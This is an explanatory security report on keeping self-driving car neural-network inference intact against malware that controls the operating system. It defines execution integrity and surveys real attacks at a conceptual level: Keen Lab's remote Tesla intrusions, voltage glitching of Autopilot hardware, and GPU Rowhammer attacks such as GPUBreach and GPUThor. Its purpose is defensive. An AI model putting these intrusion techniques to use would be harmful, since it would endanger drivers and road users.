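# Protecting neural network inference in self-driving cars when malware controls the operating system

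## How a self-driving car runs a neural network on an accelerator

A self-driving car has a driving computer that uses data from cameras and other sensors to decide on steering, braking and speed. It does much of this with neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights beforehand by training the network on examples. Running a trained network once on one input, such as a camera image, is called an inference. An inference can take billions of multiplications, too many for an ordinary processor (CPU) to finish in time, so the driving computer passes them to an accelerator, a processor that does large amounts of arithmetic in parallel.

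An accelerator runs whatever program it receives on whatever data it receives. Software on the CPU supplies both, mainly the operating system's kernel (its privileged core) and the driver, which controls the accelerator. The kernel and driver together form the operating layer. Malware that controls this layer could change what the network computes, or when the answer arrives, without altering the road or the sensors. Researchers in computer security and in real-time systems, the branch of computing concerned with deadlines, have looked for ways to protect inference even from such malware. They propose protections at various points along the path a camera image takes through the machine.

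### Driving computers in current cars

The Volvo ES90 has two NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Orin computers that can together perform about 508 trillion operations per second, according to Volvo Cars' February 2025 press release *The new, fully electric ES90*. They receive data from seven cameras, five radars, a lidar (a laser scanner) and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Volvo plans to expand its neural network from 40 million to 200 million weights on this hardware. Each Orin is a single chip with 12 Arm CPU cores, a GPU and a smaller accelerator that runs only neural networks.

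Orin's successor is DRIVE AGX Thor. According to NVIDIA's comparison of the two, Thor has 14 newer CPU cores and a peak of 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, about four times Orin's figure. The specification for Thor's developer kit (NVIDIA, 2025) also lists separate accelerators for vision and for optical flow (the motion of points between two images), 64 gigabytes of memory and a safety microcontroller. Just Auto reports that Xiaomi already sells an electric SUV with a Thor chip, the YU7.

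Tesla designs its own chips. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues took apart its Hardware 4 computer and found two identical custom chips, each with 20 Arm CPU cores, a GPU and a three-core neural processing unit (NPU), plus small processors for security and safety. Hardware 4, which Tesla also calls AI4, is still the current generation. Tesla has scrapped its planned next driving chip, according to The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*, and Elon Musk has said that the cars will stay on AI4, according to Faisal's *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (2026). Rivian also has a custom driving chip, the RAP1 (Fortune, 2025), which customers will get in 2027, according to Lambert's *Rivian* (2026).

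### What each kind of accelerator needs from software

*Hardware Accelerators for Autonomous Cars* (Islayem, Alhosani and colleagues, 2024) describes how these chips trade flexibility against efficiency in vehicles. For security, it is more useful to compare the chips by what software must load into them, because compromised software can replace whatever it loads.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the most flexible kind of accelerator in wide use. It contains hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic cores and runs programs that a compiler has translated from ordinary source code. Such a program is called a GPU kernel and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. To run one inference, the software gives the GPU a series of GPU kernels, the weights, the input, and the number of parallel threads each GPU kernel should use.

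Tensor processing units (TPUs), named after Google's chip, are a more specialised type of accelerator. They are built around a grid of cells, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum, the operation that neural networks use most. A compiler decides in advance when each block of weights enters the grid. The software then loads the weights and a list of instructions, and has little to manage while the network runs.

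TPUs are ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips designed for one kind of job. Islayem and colleagues write that ASICs do that job fast and with little power but can do little else. Tesla's NPU and Rivian's RAP1 are ASICs, and so in effect are the fixed-purpose blocks beside the GPU on Thor. Most of an optical-flow accelerator's algorithm is built into its wiring, so the software supplies little more than settings and the memory addresses of two images. Malware cannot change the wiring, but it could still supply the wrong addresses.

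An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) leaves the factory as an array of small logic cells and switchable wires without a fixed function. A configuration file, the bitstream, sets what each cell computes and which wires connect, which turns the chip into a particular circuit, such as an accelerator for one neural network. Most FPGAs lose this configuration when the power goes off, so a bootloader or driver must load the file again at every start, before the weights and input are loaded as on any other accelerator. Many FPGAs also accept a new configuration for part of the chip while the rest keeps running. Whoever controls the loading of an FPGA therefore also controls the design of the processor itself. Islayem and colleagues see FPGAs as suited to lighter networks, with fewer layers and low-precision weights.

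### The software stack and its privileges

CPUs run programs at different privilege levels. On the Arm processors in all of these cars, these are called exception levels and range from EL0 for ordinary applications to EL3 for the most trusted code. Software at one level can generally restrict the levels below it. The table follows the layout in *Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023), whose prototype ran on a board from NVIDIA's Orin generation. This report adds the last row for firmware inside the accelerator, which has no CPU exception level.

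| Software | Level | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Driving application and runtime library | EL0 | Its own memory; the commands it writes for the accelerator |
| Operating system kernel and accelerator driver (the operating layer) | EL1 | The memory of every application; when applications run; the accelerator's page tables, queues and settings |
| Hypervisor | EL2 | Which physical memory and which devices an operating system can reach |
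| Secure monitor | EL3 | Switching between the secure world and the normal world |
| Accelerator firmware | Outside the CPU's levels | The accelerator's internal start-up, scheduling and power states |

A hypervisor is a thin software layer that runs an operating system as a guest without giving it full control of the hardware. NVIDIA's software for computers in self-driving cars, long known as DriveOS and now sold as NVIDIA Halos Core, includes one. The hypervisor divides the machine into partitions and manages each partition's view of CPU and memory, according to NVIDIA's *Virtualization Concepts*. One partition holds the guest operating system, which is either Linux or QNX, a commercial system common in cars. The design keeps the privileged part small. NVIDIA's *Service Architecture* lists little more for it to do than divide up processor time and memory, pass messages between operating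 systems, support real-time automotive applications and share the GPU.

This arrangement splits the GPU driver in two. A GPU server outside the guest shares out the hardware, and a "para-virtualised" client driver inside the guest sends requests to that server instead of operating the device directly. Malware in the guest's kernel would control the client driver but would still be constrained by the server and the hypervisor. On NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are related computers for robotics, the Linux driver normally operates the GPU directly, so a compromised kernel has more control over it. Wang and colleagues built their prototype on a Jetson, so applying their results to a DriveOS car requires some care.

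### One frame in 50 milliseconds

A camera that delivers 20 frames per second produces a new frame every 50 milliseconds. The planner, the program that chooses the car's path, should receive a description of what each frame contains before the next one arrives, so the deadline is 50 ms. At 100 km/h the car covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

Wang and colleagues divide a GPU task into four phases: allocating memory, transferring code and data, dispatching and computing, and transferring the result back. A car that runs the same network all day can allocate memory and load the weights once, at start-up, and repeat only the remaining work for each frame.

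To allocate memory, the driving application, which runs at EL0, calls a runtime library. On NVIDIA's computers this library is CUDA, usually used through TensorRT, a tool that prepares a trained network to run fast on a particular GPU. The library forwards the request to the driver, at EL1. The driver finds free physical memory and records it in a page table, which translates the addresses a program uses into locations in the memory chips, one fixed-size page at a time. The GPU has its own memory management unit and page tables, and the driver gives each GPU task a separate set of tables so that tasks cannot read each other's data. The entries in these tables also determine which physical memory the GPU reads for the network's weights. If there is a hypervisor, it controls a second translation of the CPU's addresses (stage 2), which the guest kernel cannot edit.

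Next, the application reads the program and the weights from storage, and the library places them in the memory that the driver has set aside. At one byte per weight, the 200 million weights that Volvo is aiming for would fill 200 megabytes.

The frame itself travels separately, by direct memory access (DMA). The driver gives a device an address and a length, and the device reads or writes memory without using the CPU. This saves CPU time, because a two-megapixel colour image occupies about 6 megabytes and the CPU would otherwise have to copy it piece by piece. Camera hardware delivers frames this way, and a GPU has its own DMA engine for moving data in and out. NVIDIA's *Introduction to DriveOS SDK APIs* lists NvSIPL and NvStreams as the core interfaces for handling sensor data at this stage.

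The CPU's page tables do not restrict DMA, so a device using a wrong address could overwrite anything in memory, including the kernel. An IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which Arm calls an SMMU, can prevent this by translating and checking the addresses that devices use, much as page tables do for programs. Its protection depends on the software that fills in its tables, which in many computers is the operating system kernel. In an older release of NVIDIA's driving software, a separate partition outside the guest filled in the tables, to keep devices from accessing another partition's memory.

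In a desktop computer, the frame would now have to cross a cable or slot to reach the graphics card's memory. Cars mostly avoid this because the accelerator is on the same chip as the CPU and uses the same memory. Wang and colleagues give size, weight and power as the reasons for this design. NVIDIA's 2016 developer computer and the larger of its 2018 models each had two separate GPUs, while Orin and Thor have only the integrated one. According to *CUDA for Tegra*, NVIDIA's guide to its integrated chips, CPU and GPU memory are in the same physical DRAM, so a program can skip the duplicate allocation and the transfer. Halos Core loads camera frames directly into GPU memory and passes data between accelerators without copying it.

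Jetson Thor takes this sharing further. According to NVIDIA, its GPU can access ordinary CPU memory through the CPU's own page tables. The tables that the kernel maintains for its applications can therefore also control which memory the GPU accesses. The kernel can normally read and write the memory that holds the weights and the frame without going through the GPU.

Once the data is in place, the runtime library writes the application's GPU commands into a command buffer, which is memory that both the application and the GPU can access. The driver manages a ring buffer, a circular list that holds the location and size of each group of commands. An update to a GPU register named PUT signals that a new group is waiting. The GPU's command processor fetches the group, and a second register, GET, shows how far it has read. Registers like these appear to the CPU as memory addresses, which is called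 memory-mapped input and output (MMIO), so anyone who can write to those addresses can operate the GPU. On DriveOS, the hypervisor also manages the run-lists, which contain the queues due for service on the GPU.

The command processor then launches the GPU kernels, and the hardware spreads their threads over the cores. As the kernels run, the GPU reads the weights from memory. Orin's memory can deliver 205 gigabytes per second, so reading 200 megabytes of weights once takes about 1 ms, which is short compared with a 50 ms deadline. Larger models leave less time before the deadline. NVIDIA supports language models with eight billion weights on DriveOS, and at four bits per weight, one takes up 4 gigabytes. Thor's memory can deliver 273 gigabytes per second, so reading those weights once takes about 15 ms, and the model must normally read them again for every fragment of text it generates.

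Computation time depends on the network, the GPU's clock rate, and competition from other programs using the GPU. On NVIDIA's chips, firmware on a separate boot and power processor manages clocks and power, and a GPU at a lower clock rate takes longer to do the same work. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that software could not suspend a task on mainstream GPUs after launching it, so an urgent inference might have to wait for a less urgent job to finish. They also noted that the GPU's scheduler, which is part of the driver, has no information about which CPU program is urgent. NVIDIA has since listed the ability to pause and resume a context (one program's state on the GPU) among the features that CUDA 13 brings to DriveOS 7.

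When the last GPU kernel finishes, the result is in shared memory. It is typically a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The GPU signals completion either with an interrupt, which the operating system's kernel handles, or by changing a value in memory that the application checks. The application can continue only when the operating system's kernel schedules it on a CPU core. It then converts the boxes into objects on the road and passes them to the planner. In the pipeline that Islayem and colleagues describe, this stage works out safe distances and responses to traffic signs, and the car's actuators receive the resulting commands. If the whole process takes no more than 50 ms, the planner acts on what the camera has just recorded. If the operating system's kernel wakes the application 30 ms late, the results may miss this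 deadline even if the boxes are correct.

### The secure world and the trusted computing base

The operating system takes part in every stage of this route, from managing the page tables to waking the application. Chip makers have long offered trusted execution environments (TEEs) for code that should not depend on the operating system. The hardware prevents the ordinary operating system from altering the code and data inside a TEE.

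Arm's version, TrustZone, divides a chip into two worlds. The ordinary operating system and its applications run in the normal world, and a much smaller operating system runs in the secure world. The memory bus blocks the normal world from accessing the secure world's resources, but software in the secure world can access everything on the chip. The two worlds take turns on a CPU core. Software requests a switch by executing a special instruction, the secure monitor call, and the monitor at EL3 carries it out. TrustZone assigns an entire device, such as a GPU, to one world, which is awkward when both worlds need it. TEE designs for accelerators differ mainly in how they handle this.

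Any such protection depends on a trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the security guarantee to hold. Other things equal, a smaller TCB is better, because each added component may contain a flaw that voids the guarantee. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, although a car loads only part of it, and GPU drivers are also large. Wang and colleagues therefore kept most of the GPU driver out of the secure world and moved in only the functions they needed. Their TCB still contains the CPU, the GPU and its firmware, the software of the secure world, the stage-2 translation and the compiler that prepares the GPU programs.

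DriveOS also has a trusted operating system, but NVIDIA lists only cryptographic services for it, in which it uses keys on the guest's behalf without revealing them. CUDA and TensorRT run in the Linux or QNX guest. So for the camera in the example, the TCB of an ordinary inference includes the guest's kernel, the guest's half of the GPU driver, the GPU server, the hypervisor, the firmware and the chip.

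## What execution integrity means

In the camera example, the planner needs the boxes that the manufacturer's network computes from the current frame, and it needs them within 50 ms. Execution integrity combines these two requirements. Let x be the input that the sensors recorded at time t, f the approved program, θ (theta) the approved weights and D the time allowed. An inference has execution integrity when:

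the planner receives f(x; θ) no later than t + D.

"Approved" here means the manufacturer chose this program and these weights for this task. The input x includes everything the network reads, which can be more than images. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated attacks on four driving networks, and its general form for such networks also takes the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn as inputs. These networks choose the car's path, so the recipient is the program that follows the path.

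Older definitions of execution integrity mostly come from cloud computing, where a customer sends data to an untrusted server, and they set no deadline. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) requires that the probability of a user accepting a wrong answer stay below a chosen limit. The user may abort at any time, so a server that never answers still meets this requirement. In *AegisDNN*, which considers self-driving cars and robots, Xiang, Wang and colleagues give every inference a deadline, warning that a late output can be as catastrophic as a faulty one. However, they exclude deliberate delays from their threat model, arguing that a hung system is easy to notice and that a person could then take over. But a driverless car has no driver to take over, and results can arrive 30 ms late without the system seeming to hang.

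### Six conditions

The definition breaks down into six conditions, each of which malware could violate separately.

| Condition | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program approved for this task runs, and follows only paths that it allows | Malware patches a GPU kernel before launch |
| Weights | The accelerator uses θ, unchanged | Malware overwrites some weights in shared memory |
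| Input | The network reads the complete input from time t | An old frame takes the place of the current one |
| Launch settings | The addresses, sizes and thread counts are those that f requires | A GPU kernel starts with too few threads to cover the image |
| Result | Intermediate and final results reach their readers unaltered | A "pedestrian" box disappears from the list |
| Timing | The planner has the result by t + D | The operating system's kernel wakes the application too late |

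If all six hold, the planner receives f(x; θ) in time. It may also receive f(x; θ) when one fails, for example because a changed weight didn't affect this frame's boxes. It makes sense to still count that as a violation, since the same weight could change the boxes in the next frame.

Launch settings are the least familiar item in the table. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) lists all of them for an FPGA accelerator that multiplies matrices. Each job has three addresses (for the input, the weights and the output), three matrix sizes, some control settings and a start bit. Software sends these to the accelerator as 12 separate register writes, 96 bytes in all, and the accelerator runs with whatever its registers contain when the start bit arrives. A wrong address can send the result to the wrong buffer, and a wrong size can make the accelerator read past the end of its data. One pass of the small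 language model in El-Hadedy's tests takes 210 such jobs, so an attacker has many opportunities to change a setting during a single inference.

Some existing designs address most of the conditions in the table. The accelerator described in *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) can sign a record of the input, weights, output and sequence of instructions with their operands. This roughly covers the first five conditions, but not timing. Wang and colleagues include timing among their goals, along with intact code and data, protected transfers and a correctly configured GPU. They observed in 2023 that existing TEEs for GPUs mostly dealt with confidentiality and integrity, and that TEEs with timing guarantees covered only the CPU.

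### Related properties

Execution integrity holds when the approved program and weights produce the output from the current frame, on time. The output can still be wrong, as when a network overlooks a pedestrian in fog. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also treats accuracy and execution integrity as separate problems. It classes a non-existent pedestrian in a model's output as a hallucination, and discusses the risk that an accelerator without a TEE exposes weights and sensor data to the operating system.

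Execution integrity also does not make a network robust to adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to mislead it. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a well-known case. The researchers put small stickers on the road at an intersection, and a Tesla Model S in Autosteer mode misidentified them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming one. The attack required no access to the car's computer. All six conditions held, because the camera recorded the stickers as they were and the network processed the image as designed.

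More recent networks remain vulnerable to misleading images. Bouzidi and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In the first, they simulated a printed patch on a nearby vehicle, which would leave execution integrity intact, as the stickers did. In the second, they assumed an attacker who intercepts the camera feed, and they changed each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The four networks then caused collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios. This second attack violates the input condition because the network no longer reads what the camera recorded. Protecting the frame after capture would stop this attack but not the patch.

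Execution integrity is also separate from confidentiality. Hua and colleagues offer a mode that protects only confidentiality, in which the accelerator encrypts everything that leaves the chip, whatever instructions it receives. A malicious host could then make the accelerator compute nonsense without learning any secrets. A network whose weights are public can still have execution integrity. Secrecy helps protect integrity indirectly, since Xiang and colleagues note that attackers who flip bits in a network commonly need to know its structure and where its critical data is in memory.

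Secure boot checks software signatures when a computer starts. After an hour of driving, the computer has processed 72,000 frames from a single camera running at 20 frames per second, and malware that entered through a flaw in signed software could have been active for most of that time. El-Hadedy assumes secure boot but still treats the operating system, drivers and applications as potentially hostile once the machine is running. Checking again when the GPU program loads shortens the unchecked period but does not eliminate it. In *SAGE*, a design for NVIDIA GPUs, the GPU must return a correct checksum within a time limit. According to *SAGE* (2022), this shows that the right code is in place and has started at the right point, but tracking its execution from there requires a separate system.

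Functional safety deals with hazards from malfunctions, including random hardware faults such as a particle strike that flips a bit in memory. The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, and Wu and colleagues name DRIVE AGX Thor as one of only a few products that conform to it at its strictest level, ASIL D. A random flip in the weights also violates execution integrity, but it is easier to guard against than malware. Two computers that run the same network and compare results will catch most random faults, because the same fault is unlikely to strike both. Malware that controls both computers can make them report the same false result. An attacker can also choose which bits to flip, and Xiang and colleagues cite an attack that makes a network useless by flipping very few.

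### Hard cases

Suppose a car has one network for motorways and another for parking, both with valid signatures, and malware launches the parking network at 100 km/h. Every file passes a signature check, but the code and weights conditions fail because the manufacturer approved this f and θ only for parking. A verifier needs to know which network is approved for the current situation, as well as which networks are genuine.

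A replayed frame raises a similar problem. If malware feeds the network a frame from ten seconds ago, when the road was empty, both the frame and the result are genuine, but the input condition fails because x must date from time t. A replay check can miss this if it covers the job but not the input data. El-Hadedy's design gives each approved job a sequence number, and a hardware gate in front of the accelerator rejects any job that is not newer than the last one it accepted. But the job specifies only the address of the input, and El-Hadedy leaves the protection of the data at that address to other mechanisms. Malware could therefore submit a new job and place an old frame at the input address. To prevent this, a trusted component would have to tie the pixels to a time or frame number.

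Execution integrity requires a correct answer by the deadline. If the answer arrives 30 ms late, a car moving at 100 km/h has travelled another 0.8 metres, and at the deadline the planner had only an older description of the road. Many security researchers would call this a loss of availability, as Wang and colleagues do. Here it counts as a loss of execution integrity because the planner has to act whether or not the answer has arrived. This makes integrity harder to achieve than under the cloud definitions. A system that detects tampering and discards the result has prevented a false answer, but it has preserved execution integrity only if a correct answer still arrives in time.

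The most technical difficulty is that two correct runs can give slightly different numbers. Computers usually store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 again gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first makes the total 1008, which rounds to 1010. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), NVIDIA's software libraries use different GPU kernels, which add in different orders, depending on the chip and the shape of the matrices. GPU matrix units also round differently from one generation to the next.

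The expression f(x; θ) must therefore stand for the set of all results that the approved program can produce on the approved hardware. A car manufacturer can make this set very small because it controls the model, the implementation and the device. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if these three stay the same and the GPU kernels are suitable, a verifier can rerun the model and test for exact equality. Using integers also helps, because their sums do not depend on the order of addition unless a number grows too large for its storage. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) applies this to small Arm devices, where eight-bit arithmetic makes the result independent of which routine the software selects.

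A check that repeats the calculation on a different type of processor generally has to accept some difference between the results, and malware could try to hide a change within that tolerance. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this with attacks designed to stay just inside the limits. Up to 2.4% of attacks on a language model succeeded when the limits were based on the worst rounding errors possible in theory. None succeeded when the limits were based on differences measured between real GPUs, which were 100 to 1,000 times smaller for such models.

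Even a tiny difference could occasionally change which path a car takes. The networks Bouzidi and colleagues attacked score each candidate path and select the one with the highest score, often by a small margin. If two paths were almost tied, two correct runs could select different ones, and both would satisfy the definition. This should be rare, since the changes Bouzidi and colleagues made to the images were far larger than rounding errors.

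### WarpGuard's five attack classes

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on programs that use both a CPU and a GPU into five classes. Its main example is a robot whose CPU application selects a neural network and launches it on the GPU. The paper assumes that the operating system, the driver and CUDA can be trusted, and that the attacker exploits a flaw in the application or in a GPU kernel, for instance by manipulating sensor data.

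In class A, the attacker hijacks the CPU application's control flow, the order in which it executes its instructions. The attacker typically writes past the end of a buffer to overwrite a return address, the stored location where the program continues after a function ends. Class B is the same kind of attack inside a GPU kernel. Return addresses on NVIDIA GPUs are at predictable positions in each thread's memory, and Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced an attack that overwrites one on a Jetson Orin Nano. Both classes violate the code condition, although the program files remain intact. A hijacked CPU application could also violate any of the other conditions, because it prepares the launch and handles the result.

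Class C also violates the code condition, but here the attacker alters the GPU kernel itself, on disk or in memory, before it reaches the GPU. The CPU treats a GPU kernel as data, so the CPU's control flow looks normal. A careful attacker can also leave the GPU kernel's branches unchanged and alter only the arithmetic between them.

In Class D, the attacker replaces one genuine GPU kernel with another, much like using the parking network on the motorway. In the robot example, the attacker replaces the obstacle detector with a network for another task that reports "no obstacle" on most inputs. This violates the code condition and, because the whole network has changed, the weights condition.

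In class E, the correct GPU kernel runs, but the attacker changes its launch configuration, which is the number of thread blocks and the number of threads in each. A GPU kernel may use these numbers to calculate how many steps each thread takes and which memory it reads, so changing them can alter the result without any forbidden jump. This attack violates the launch settings condition, but class E covers only part of that condition, because the configuration WarpGuard records omits the addresses of the input, weights and output, which are part of every job in El-Hadedy's list.

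The classes thus deal mainly with code, and none covers altered weights in an otherwise correct network, a false input, a changed result or a missed deadline. Lindenmeier and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change only data inside the GPU, and say they know of no practical demonstration. This exclusion is reasonable if the attacker must first find a flaw in a GPU kernel. But malware that controls the operating system can normally overwrite the weights or the input frame directly, so the GPU could run every instruction in its approved order and still compute on the wrong data.

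*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar gap in small embedded devices. In its example, an attacker leaves a robot arm's command unchanged but alters the command's parameter, which makes an authorised movement harmful. Its "operation execution integrity" therefore requires valid control flow and requires each critical variable, when the program uses it, to hold the value the program last assigned. The same rule could cover weights and intermediate results in an inference, but it sets no deadline. WarpGuard's checks also lack a deadline, so they would accept an inference that followed approved paths but finished 30 ms late.

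## How malware can reach the operating layer of a driving computer

Malware that controls the operating system can do far more than the attackers Lindenmeier and colleagues consider, so it matters how hard that control is to gain. Security researchers have taken over Tesla's driving computers remotely, starting from a car's wireless connections, and with physical access to the computer on a workbench. In 2026, several groups took over entire workstations from an ordinary program running on the GPU, though nobody has publicly shown this in a car.

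Most of these attacks aim for root, the administrator account on Linux. A root user can normally load a new driver into the kernel or replace an existing one, so an attacker with root also controls the operating layer unless the manufacturer has restricted this.

### Remote entry into Tesla cars, 2016 and 2017

An attacker can break into a car remotely, and cars with the same software usually share its flaws. In 2015, researchers remotely accessed a Jeep Cherokee's infotainment system and interfered with its driving functions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, according to *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026).

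In 2016, Tencent's Keen Security Lab remotely broke into a Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. *Free-Fall* (Nie, Liu and Du, 2017) describes how the team got in through the web browser on the central touchscreen. Many Teslas had saved the login for the guest Wi-Fi at Tesla's body shops and charging stations and would join it automatically, so the team imitated that network and directed the browser to its own web page. The browser and the Linux kernel underneath it were years out of date, and the kernel still had a well-known flaw from 2013. Together, these weaknesses gave the team root access to the infotainment computer.

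From there the team moved to the gateway, a small computer between the infotainment system and the CAN bus, the network that connects the controllers for the doors, lights, brakes and other functions. The gateway checked new firmware only with a checksum, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the firmware can recalculate it. The team installed its own firmware and could then send any message on the CAN bus, or block some genuine ones, while the car was moving. Nie and colleagues warned that blocking certain messages from the stability control system would be quite dangerous. This attack did not involve the Autopilot computer.

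Tesla sent out an update ten days after receiving the report. It introduced code signing, so the car should accept only firmware with Tesla's cryptographic signature. Tesla also moved the infotainment computer to a much newer kernel and fixed almost all of the well-known kernel flaws.

The 2017 intrusion therefore took more work. According to *Over-the-Air* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the browser still had a usable flaw, but it ran in a sandbox that let it open only two device interfaces. Both belonged to NVIDIA's software for the Tegra, the chip in the infotainment computer, and the browser presumably needed them for graphics. One interface led to a kernel driver called nvmap, where the team found a previously unknown flaw, now listed as CVE-2017-6261. The flaw was a counting error that let an ordinary program change kernel memory. The team thus entered the kernel through the type of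 driver that forms part of the operating layer, but on the infotainment computer and not yet on the driving computer.

The team then reached the Autopilot computer from the infotainment computer without passing through the gateway. A program that installed updates on the Autopilot computer ran as root and accepted some commands from the infotainment computer without checking who had sent them. The team misused two of these commands to obtain root. Separately, the team bypassed the gateway's new signature check by exploiting an error in how the gateway handled file names.

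Nie and colleagues believed this was the first public demonstration of hacking an Autopilot module. They gained root access but did not describe going further or changing the neural networks. They tested the Autopilot flaw on an older software build than the one they used to get from the browser to the gateway, so they did not document the entire path from Wi-Fi to Autopilot on a single build.

Tesla fixed the browser flaw soon after the report and switched to a much newer browser engine in early 2018. Keen Lab's 2019 report describes gaining root on the Autopilot computer again, on a later build. These flaws are many years old, and current Teslas have different hardware and software. But any driving computer that accepts updates needs some connection to the outside, and in 2017 the update program was the weak point.

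### Physical access to Tesla's Autopilot computer

Keen Lab's remote attacks relied partly on what the team learned by taking hardware apart. Inside the infotainment unit, the team found an unprotected memory card with log files that showed how the car updated its firmware. Attackers can also use physical access alone to compromise a car.

In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin, including Kühnapfel and Werling, presented a voltage glitching attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer. If a processor's supply voltage drops for a tiny fraction of a second, the processor may skip an instruction or get a wrong result. An attacker who times the drop to coincide with a security check can make the processor continue as if the check had succeeded. The Berlin team gained root access this way and could extract code and user data. The group's later *Glitching AP4* extended the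 work to Hardware 4.

This attack requires no flaw in the software, which makes it hard to fix in cars already on the road. An update can make some checks harder to skip, for example by repeating them, but it cannot change the chip or any start-up code permanently built into it. But the attacker needs physical access to the computer, electronic equipment and time, and must repeat the attack on each car. Access gained through a glitch may also end at the next restart, when the computer checks its software again.

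The people with this much access are mainly owners, workshops and thieves. An owner might want to unlock features, while a dishonest workshop could install malware in a customer's car. The greater danger to other cars is probably indirect, because someone who can read one driving computer's software can search it for flaws to exploit remotely, much as the memory card helped Keen Lab.

### Rowhammer attacks from an ordinary GPU program

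Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness in memory chips. DRAM, the usual type of main memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every row regularly (every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6 graphics memory). Each time a program accesses a row, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. Enough accesses between two refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, even if the program has no permission to write there. Modern memory chips are designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers can divert this defence by also accessing decoy rows.

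Researchers have known about Rowhammer in CPU memory for more than a decade. GPUHammer (2025) was the first such attack on GPU memory, and it only damaged data such as a network's weights. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on three attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, that can take over the whole machine. In each case, the attacker starts as an ordinary user who can run programs on the GPU but has no root or physical access.

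All three attacks target the GPU's page tables. On a separate graphics card, the driver keeps these tables in the card's own memory, close enough to the attacker's data that the attacker can hammer them. A single flipped bit can make an entry in the attacker's page table point to the wrong memory location. If that location holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

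*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to CPU memory. Each page table entry has a field that specifies whether an address is in GPU or CPU memory. By changing this field, the attacker can read and write all of the CPU's memory, including the kernel's. Hu and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards from two generations and found bit flips on nearly all of the RTX A6000 workstation cards. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gets much the same access by flipping a bit one level higher, in the page directory, which points to the page tables. It produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000, according to Tom's Hardware.

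An IOMMU stops both of these attacks by blocking the GPU's access to most CPU memory, whatever the GPU's page tables contain. However, it is turned off on many computers, and Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that this is the default BIOS setting.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) succeeds even when the IOMMU is on and working as designed. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some CPU memory, because the driver and the GPU exchange messages there. The attacker uses the hijacked GPU to corrupt data in this shared area. The driver relies on that data and, because it runs in the kernel, ends up writing to kernel memory that the GPU could not reach itself. This gives the attacker root access. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News that this last step depends on memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver. Fixing those bugs could therefore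 block this step, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory.

That alone violates execution integrity. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of mathematical routines, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of networks that used the library fell from as much as 80% to zero, although the weights and the files on disk had not changed.

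These three attacks assume that ECC is off. ECC stores extra bits with the data that let the memory system correct one flipped bit in each small block and detect two. It is off by default on many workstation cards because it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommended switching it on as the main defence, and this worked as long as attackers could produce only a few scattered flips.

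*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produces far more bit flips than earlier attacks. Those attacks accessed the rows next to the target about as often as the decoy rows, whereas GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target and accesses them up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA workstation card. With so many flips, two or three occasionally occur in the same 16-byte block. The tests found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three, and ECC cannot correct either.

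The table compares the four attacks. The number of flips is for an RTX A6000 with ECC off, as listed by Lin and colleagues.

| Attack | What it corrupts | With the IOMMU on | With ECC on | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | GPU page table | Fails | Fails | 758 |
| GeForge | GPU page directory | Fails | Fails | 18 |
| GPUBreach | GPU page table, then driver data in CPU memory | Gives root | Fails | 45 |
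| GPUThor | GPU page table, then CPU memory | Gives root with a triple flip | Gives root | 114,488 |

Hu and colleagues give a higher figure for GDDRHammer, about 2,000 bit flips per gigabyte, but GPUThor still caused more than 50 times as many per gigabyte on the same type of card.

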